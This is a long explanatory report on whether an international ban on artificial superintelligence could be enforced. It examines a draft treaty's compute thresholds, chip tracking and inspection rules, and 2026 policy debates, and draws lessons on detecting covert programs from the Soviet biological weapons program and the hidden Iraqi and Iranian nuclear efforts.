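# Could a ban on superintelligence be enforced? Detecting covert AI programs and the record of hidden weapons programs

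## What a superintelligence moratorium would ban and how it would be enforced

A superintelligence moratorium would be an international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) until stated conditions are met. ASI is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a moratorium believe that developers do not yet know how to make such a system do what people want, and that one failure could kill everyone. No such agreement is in force. The most common objection is that nobody could enforce it, because some government or well-funded group would run a covert program, a prohibited project hidden from the other parties.

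Meeting that objection takes both verification and enforcement. Verification means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence that another is following the rules. Enforcement is whatever the parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation, from diplomacy and sanctions to military force. Evidence of a covert program helps only if it arrives early enough for others to act before the program succeeds, a standard known in arms control as timely detection. The evidence must also be accurate, because a false alarm could lead to sanctions against a country that had complied, or even to its bombing.

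Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed plan so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen treaty articles, nearly all with a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. They offer the text as an illustration for negotiators and call its numbers best guesses. The proposed halt could last for decades. They suggest it might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse.

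### What goes into an AI system

Inspectors would have to search for the inputs to ASI, which are chips, algorithms and data, because the aim is to stop developers before ASI exists. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs improve. Specialized chips do the arithmetic. The algorithms are the methods for building and adjusting the model. The data are the text, code, images and practice problems it learns from.

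Computation is the easiest of the three to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Hardware is usually measured against the H100, a data center chip made by Nvidia. A mix of chips with the computing capacity of 16 H100s counts as 16 H100-equivalents. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and about twice that in an 8-bit format. If 16 H100s run in the 8-bit format at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

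Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed to train a capable model. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. A rule that limited only the size of training runs would therefore weaken every year, even if everyone obeyed it, so the draft restricts research as well as hardware. It also counts methods of selecting and generating data as AI methods, and requires developers to show inspectors the training data for any run of medium size.

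### The draft agreement

The draft legally defines ASI as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The working rules therefore set limits on things that people can count. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is treated as trying to build ASI, whatever their stated purpose.

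| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training within those two limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, listed techniques only |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents, or above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Declared site, continuous monitoring |

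Developers were already commonly exceeding the top threshold when Scher and colleagues chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the threshold low because they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect, and because they thought setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The separate limit for existing models covers the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall them, but it could forbid large modifications. The draft also lets officials exempt activities they judge safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above the top threshold.

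For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would hand over all its code and data before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official list. This rule would also help expose forbidden research, since an unfamiliar technique in the code is evidence of it.

Under the hardware rules, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory and place it in a declared site, meaning a facility the country has reported to inspectors. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their hardware and continue running existing models on it, monitored by cameras, power meters and resident inspectors. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have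 to switch them off. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. However, enforcing it would require finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect large data centers to be easy to find and clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult.

The parties would track each new chip through production, sale and installation. They would refuse nearly all sales to countries outside the agreement and halt production at any plant they could not monitor. This part of the plan depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. According to the proposal, Taiwan's disputed status need not be an obstacle. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international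 nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover AI chips.

A moratorium would restrict research that advances AI capabilities or undermines verification. The draft prohibits some of this research and allows the rest, which it calls "controlled", to continue under supervision. Restricted research includes training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper, methods for spreading a training run across scattered sites, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. More efficient chips are included partly because data centers that draw less power are easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, the parties would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations, though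 Scher and colleagues present these methods as a starting point that would need ongoing revision.

### From suspicion to force

Evidence of violations would come from three sources. The first is national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring by satellites, signals intelligence and similar tools. The second is whistleblowers, and the draft promises asylum to them and their families. The third is challenge inspections, which a party could demand at short notice at any suspect site in another country. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

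The agreement is governed by an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China and which approves challenge inspections by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, and these are the two countries best placed to build ASI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It has the same FLOP thresholds, but a simple majority of its 15-member council can order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. Scher and colleagues chose the two-member council because they think no agreement can work without both powers and that fewer vetoes allow quicker decisions. To address distrust, they would have each power run its own verification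 effort, with full access to everything the common inspectorate learns. That helps, but it leaves verification to intelligence agencies in the cases where an inspection would matter most.

Enforcement would proceed by steps. A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which are cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seizure of chips, and military strikes to destroy AI hardware. These must be limited to stopping ASI, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would end the attack. Any party with "credible evidence" could act against members or non-members without prior permission, and the council would review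 the action afterward. Other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate.

A country could not avoid this by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

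### The case that someone would cheat

A ban would increase the reward for cheating. With its rivals' laboratories shut, a government could take the lead with even a modest secret effort, and leaders who expected ASI to obey them might hope for lasting military and economic dominance. Cheating would also be easier to hide because the government's own police and ministries would conduct the search for domestic chips. Scher and colleagues concede that this census may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines it, and that work on alternative kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

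A moratorium also could not tolerate the exceptions that other treaties survive. The NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. That is a respectable record for nuclear policy, but on the proposal's premises, a single exception to an ASI ban anywhere would be a catastrophe.

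Delay also favors a cheater. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 in five years (10,000 divided by 3⁵), and inspectors would have to find hardware small enough to fit in a closet. Restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they are the hardest part of the ban to check. Suspicion could destroy the agreement even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders would have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building ASI themselves.

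They reply that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will is missing. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project, because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. Leaders who took even a 10 percent chance of extinction seriously would pay for thorough inspections, submit to them, and back them with force. Such leaders would also see less reason to cheat, because they would expect everybody to lose a race to ASI. The proposal for governments not yet persuaded is to start with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement in stages.

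This answer works best against a potential cheater who shares the fear, but the most likely cheater is a government that does not. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, and they spell out military action in the treaty text to deter leaders who wrongly think ASI would benefit them. However, the threat of punishment does little to deter a government that expects to stay hidden. Governments with the political will to enforce a ban can fund better detection, but they cannot do without it.

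The claim of technical sufficiency depended on the state of AI in August 2025. The paper judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much themselves. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether anyone was training a new model, which is far easier to establish than what a finished model is being used for. The paper warned that verification would become harder, and might become impossible, if capabilities kept advancing. A year later Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly summer 2025, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a moratorium agreed today would need more intrusive monitoring from the start, including of how finished models are used.

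### Politics in late 2026

Public debate has shifted considerably since the draft appeared, mostly toward proposals milder than a moratorium. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that the world lacks the means to slow down if the need arises, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

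The heads of the companies went further on September 12, when Amodei published his essay. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

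Pacing, as Amodei describes it, would slow AI development without halting model training or technical progress. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The most ambitious international measure he has raised is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). A moratorium would be harder to enforce than a missile cap. A few hidden missiles above a high cap change little, but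 a ban on ASI sets the cap at zero, so one hidden success would defeat it.

Even pacing met resistance in Washington. President Donald Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traced his position to rivalry with China and a preference for minimal regulation, and described Congress as divided. David Sacks, a former Trump official, publicized the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. This is the cheating objection applied to a weaker measure than a ban, and adversaries could catch up without any secrecy. Amodei accepts part of the argument. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a ban on the most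 advanced AI, so far without success.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Trump also issued an executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The accord's name can be confusing because "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, and the accord has nothing to do with a ban on ASI.

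Diplomacy is at an early stage. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both wanted some joint guardrails but did not say what they would be. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. His office said Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. None of these initiatives would halt ASI development or give one country the right to inspect another's data centers.

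### Evidence from other fields

No ban on ASI exists to study, so all the evidence on whether a covert program would escape detection is indirect. Histories of secret biological and nuclear weapons programs describe how governments deceived inspectors, but those governments were hiding pathogens and uranium, whereas AI chips sit in ordinary commercial buildings all over the world. Counts across many such programs can show how often concealment failed, though they omit any program that was never found. Theories of inspection and deterrence explain when cheating would be worthwhile, given assumptions about the odds of getting caught and the value of success, but for ASI both are guesses.

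Other evidence concerns AI directly. Engineers can estimate the power and heat of a hidden data center, though no state is known to have tried to hide one from treaty inspectors. Past research papers show how few chips some advances needed, but the researchers worked openly and had no reason to use fewer chips to avoid detection. Chip smuggling today involves the relevant hardware, but the smugglers are evading export controls, which don't put inspectors in the receiving country. Tests of verification equipment show whether a device works, though they don't show whether a hostile government would allow it. Scher and colleagues think the arms treaties they cite as models show that governments can put such a plan into practice, but not whether it would work.

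## The Soviet biological weapons program, hidden under a treaty without inspections

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A few months earlier its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons program. They kept it running for about twenty years, and Western governments learned its true size only after senior scientists defected. Critics of an ASI moratorium fear a very similar case, in which a superpower signs a ban and breaks it from the start.

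### The convention and Biopreparat

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its weapons, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Its draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a statement to the US Congress by a leading historian of the program. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors, and the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

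A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The convention also allows work on pathogens for vaccines and other protective purposes, so the same laboratory could be legal or illegal depending on what its staff intended and how much of a pathogen they produced.

The Soviet program began in 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top secret 1971 order that created Biopreparat, an organization that passed for a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Other parts of the program were housed in the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities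 across the program, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

Much of the program's strength was in standby factories. At least seven or eight of them could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. One, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. An inspector looking for a stockpile at such a plant might have found only idle equipment that a pharmaceutical company could also use.

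The program's results did not match its scale. By 1990 Soviet scientists had proof-tested 13 agents, but the stockpiles still held strains with no genetic modification. The delivery systems were aircraft bombs and spray tanks, which could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Official Soviet records of the decision remain secret, so historians rely mainly on interviews with scientists who did not attend the key meetings. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw Soviet biology falling behind the West and concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if the military benefited. Colleagues credited him with saying "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though he may never have said it. His ally General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing program and was defending it against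 officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such decisions to the defense ministry.

Many people in the program also believed that the United States was cheating. Former scientists recalled compulsory briefings where the KGB told them that American research on biological weapons continued. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities in August 1972, while the government was converting them to cancer research, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of a closed weapons laboratory could disprove. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the United States was not cheating but may not have passed the information on.

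From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that an offensive program continued in secret, and they ended the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with Soviet officials and noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Those papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. Both statements can be true, since the deception could have enlarged the anthrax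 program without causing the decision to violate the convention.

A right of inspection would have given honest officials in Moscow evidence to challenge the KGB's briefings. The same problem could arise with AI. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argues that perceptions of a rival, rather than its actual capabilities, may drive the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

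### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution.

The first report in the West came that October from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then reexamined satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site. The declassified files in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that national technical means had recorded the emergency, though nobody recognized it until rumors led the analysts to look in the right place.

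By March 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" that Compound 19 still had an active biological weapons program. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but did not think the evidence showed current production, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*.

The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he doubted the accident theory. The intelligence came mostly from second-hand reports, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped discredit an American accusation that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988 he brought Soviet physicians to the United States, where they described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal,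 and 64 deaths. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account.

Intelligence officials were unconvinced. Major General David Einsel pointed out in a 1988 memo, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, that two-thirds of the victims were men and that no household had more than one case. Families who shared bad meat should have fallen ill together, whereas an accident that exposed people at work would produce this pattern.

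Meselson gained access to the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team visited in June 1992 and August 1993 and published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, surviving hospital lists, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

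Investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometers away. Contaminated meat would not explain why people fell ill along a straight line from a military laboratory.

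Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip were army reservists who had attended classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday, April 2. According to airport records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 percent of reports for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. From this evidence, the researchers concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 into the air on April 2.

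The study also found that a single release could account for all the deaths, including the later ones. American analysts had attributed those to meat from infected cattle because they wrongly assumed that inhaled anthrax develops within days. Meselson and colleagues found that people most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, and in one fatal case 43 days after.

Meselson's team could not determine exactly how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind had died. According to one set of monkey data, adjusted for humans, a dose of about nine inhaled spores would kill that share of people. The team's model of the plume implied that each worker inhaled roughly two of every billion spores released, which would put the total at about four billion spores, or a few milligrams. Other assumptions about how many spores it takes to kill gave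 a figure 150 times larger, nearly a gram. US defense intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms, and a veteran of the American weapons program said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers.

The amount mattered because a laboratory doing legal vaccine research might lose a gram of spores but would have no good reason to hold kilograms. The 1994 study did not establish what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing. Later accounts from people in the Soviet program indicate that the compound was producing anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. It took fifteen years and the fall of the Soviet government to establish the source of this one accident. In the meantime, Moscow had moved production to Stepnogorsk.

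### Defectors, denials and the trilateral process

After Sverdlovsk, the West had a suspect site but did not know the extent of the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s.

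That changed in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He described the organization's enormous scope and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. His account showed that the Reagan administration's accusations, which many scientists had thought exaggerated, had understated the program.

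The British and American governments kept Pasechnik's information quiet. President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, when the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power were pressing concerns. The two countries' ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Soviet papers published with *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Foreign Ministry had suggested in January exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the diplomats gave way. The papers also show that after the ambassadors' protest, the official who oversaw military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart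 with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons."

By Leitenberg's count, British and American officials raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but the program continued. They obtained visits to some sites in January 1991, and the visiting experts left more suspicious than before. But the treaty gave their governments no right to return or to inspect other sites.

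Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it. After further defections, Britain and the United States said that September that the program was continuing, and they pressed Russia into a Trilateral Statement that promised access to its defense ministry's biological facilities. Talks on carrying out the statement failed between 1993 and 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling and Yeltsin for losing interest, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the military officials who had run the program, but they kept their jobs, so access depended on the consent of a government whose officials had reason to conceal the program.

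Funding for civilian work was more effective than diplomacy. American and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and the visits that came with the money assured outsiders that the new work was legitimate. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that nobody outside could tell whether offensive work continued there.

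In the 1990s, other governments tried to repair the convention itself by negotiating a protocol that would have added visits to randomly selected sites and rapid investigations of suspected violations. According to Klotz (2019), the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. The protocol never became law, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### How far the gaps carry over to AI

The challenge inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues would fix the convention's most obvious fault, its lack of inspections, though the American and Chinese vetoes over them resemble the veto Moscow held in the Security Council. The trilateral process also suggests that a signed promise of access is worth little if the host's armed forces oppose the visits. The draft improves on the convention by reversing the burden of proof. Western governments had to show that a Soviet laboratory was making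 weapons, whereas the owner of a declared chip cluster would have to satisfy inspectors that it was complying, although this rule would not help with undeclared sites.

A covert AI program could hide behind civilian work at least as easily as a biological weapons program. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, the political scientist Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements, because civilian and military users share it widely and their activities look alike. AI chips have both properties. A data center running permitted models also resembles the Soviet standby factories, because its owner could switch it to forbidden training without building anything. Chips can be counted, however, whereas no register of anthrax could be complete, because a few bacteria can grow into tons. Since advanced chips don't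 multiply, inspectors with good production and sales records could ask where the missing ones had gone.

The comparison with AI is weakest on physical size. A fermenter in a weapons plant looks like one in a vaccine factory, and the release at Sverdlovsk may have weighed less than a gram. A large AI project needs scarce chips and a lot of power, which is the best reason to think that a covert one would be discovered sooner than Biopreparat was. But if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, a covert AI program would come to resemble a biological one. A finished model is already small enough for a thief or a government to copy and carry away on a few disks.

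The Soviet record also gives little reason to expect insiders to expose a covert program quickly. Tens of thousands of people worked in the biological program, yet about eighteen years passed between the decision to expand it and Pasechnik's defection. Few of them knew much about the program. Soviet officials classified it more highly than the nuclear program, and even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the military planned to use the weapons. AI researchers in open societies change employers and travel freely, so some might talk much sooner. A closed state could still isolate its researchers, and if AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to defect.

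Governments were reluctant to accuse the Soviet Union even when they had good evidence. Britain and the United States had Pasechnik's testimony for more than six months before they protested, and they protested privately because they wanted other things from Gorbachev. The United States and China would probably hesitate in the same way to accuse each other over an AI project during a trade negotiation. Some caution is reasonable because suspicions can be wrong, as the yellow rain affair showed. By one count, 44 countries have been suspected of seeking bioweapons since 1915, many of them probably wrongly. But the United States could tolerate the delay in 1990. It had given up biological weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and its nuclear deterrent did not depend on what Biopreparat was doing. A government that believed a rival was months away from ASI could not take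 a year to exchange private notes.

### Lewis's case against an AI agreement

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) draws a pessimistic conclusion from this history about a narrower problem, the use of AI to make biological weapons. He was responding to renewed calls for an international agreement after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria. He calls these proposals "disconnected from reality".

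He thinks an agreement requires governments to see the same threat and agree that they must deal with it. The Cuban Missile Crisis and memories of the Second World War created both conditions for nuclear arms control. He sees nothing similar now. Russia's thinking is unclear, and China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing development. He would also keep the number of participants small, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down.

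Lewis's other objection concerns verification. Equipment for brewing beer can also produce biological agents, and restrictions on breweries were even considered in early proposals for controls. Remote monitoring is a poor substitute for inspections that a country consents to. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to show weapons production.

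The Soviet case supports much of this. Moscow signed the convention but did not share the American judgment that biological weapons were of little use, and it cheated. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, another 2026 argument against signing an AI treaty, makes a similar point using the naval limits of the 1920s. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, the other signatories had fleets organized around rules that Japan no longer recognized.

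Some evidence counts against Lewis's view that the great powers see the danger too differently. In February 2026, NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA (2026) reported "significant agreement" in unofficial US-China talks on the biological risks facing both countries. They called for the two countries to assess those risks together, including risks from the use of AI in the life sciences. But the participants did not speak for their governments, and their first priority was stopping terrorists and other non-state groups, a goal both governments can support without giving anything up. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China under President Joe Biden, accepts that a deal is "extremely unlikely today" but argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that Washington can take steps now to make one more likely. Shared fear can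 also grow during negotiations, so its absence in August 2026 is a better reason to doubt that a treaty will come soon than to avoid starting talks.

Lewis's point about verification does not apply well to a ban on ASI, because a brewery can be converted to make biological agents but not to train a frontier AI model. Lewis would start by asking what governments need to add to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. That might be easier than writing a new treaty, but the convention lacks the inspections that an AI agreement would need, and the United States withdrew from the last serious attempt to add them.

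## Nuclear programs that inspectors missed: Iraq before 1991 and Iran

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the NPT has inspectors. Countries that join it without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and let the inspectors in, but during the 1980s it spent billions of dollars on a secret bomb program. The IAEA missed the program, and Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated it until after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran later built two uranium enrichment plants in secret, but outsiders exposed both before they began operating.

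### Safeguards before 1991

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share, typically to more than 90 percent for a bomb. Making this material is the hardest step in building a bomb, so the IAEA's inspection system, called safeguards, accounts for uranium and plutonium. Each country declares how much it has and where, and inspectors visit to measure the material and compare it with the records. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that both metals are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

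The inspectors had broader legal powers than they used. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the IAEA for 28 years, sets out the history in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The standard agreement, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, gave the agency the right and the duty to make sure that all of a country's nuclear material was under safeguards. The drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material a country had reported. But for the next twenty years, inspectors checked one declared facility at a time and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

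The IAEA could have demanded a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it never did so in Iraq before the war. There is also no record of another government requesting one or offering evidence to justify it, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments assumed countries without nuclear weapons would keep their treaty promises, so they thought it was enough to check declarations.

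### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq's main nuclear site was Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors went there twice a year to see two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1982, Iraqi scientists used other buildings at Tuwaitha to develop methods of enriching uranium. They later told inspectors that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 had prompted the secret program.

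Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used machines called calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply than those of the heavier uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. American scientists had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, then abandoned them for a better process, gaseous diffusion. The Iraqis started from unclassified American data, added modern computer controls and ran the machines on their country's cheap electricity. They had also considered gaseous diffusion but decided against it, partly because buying the equipment might attract attention.

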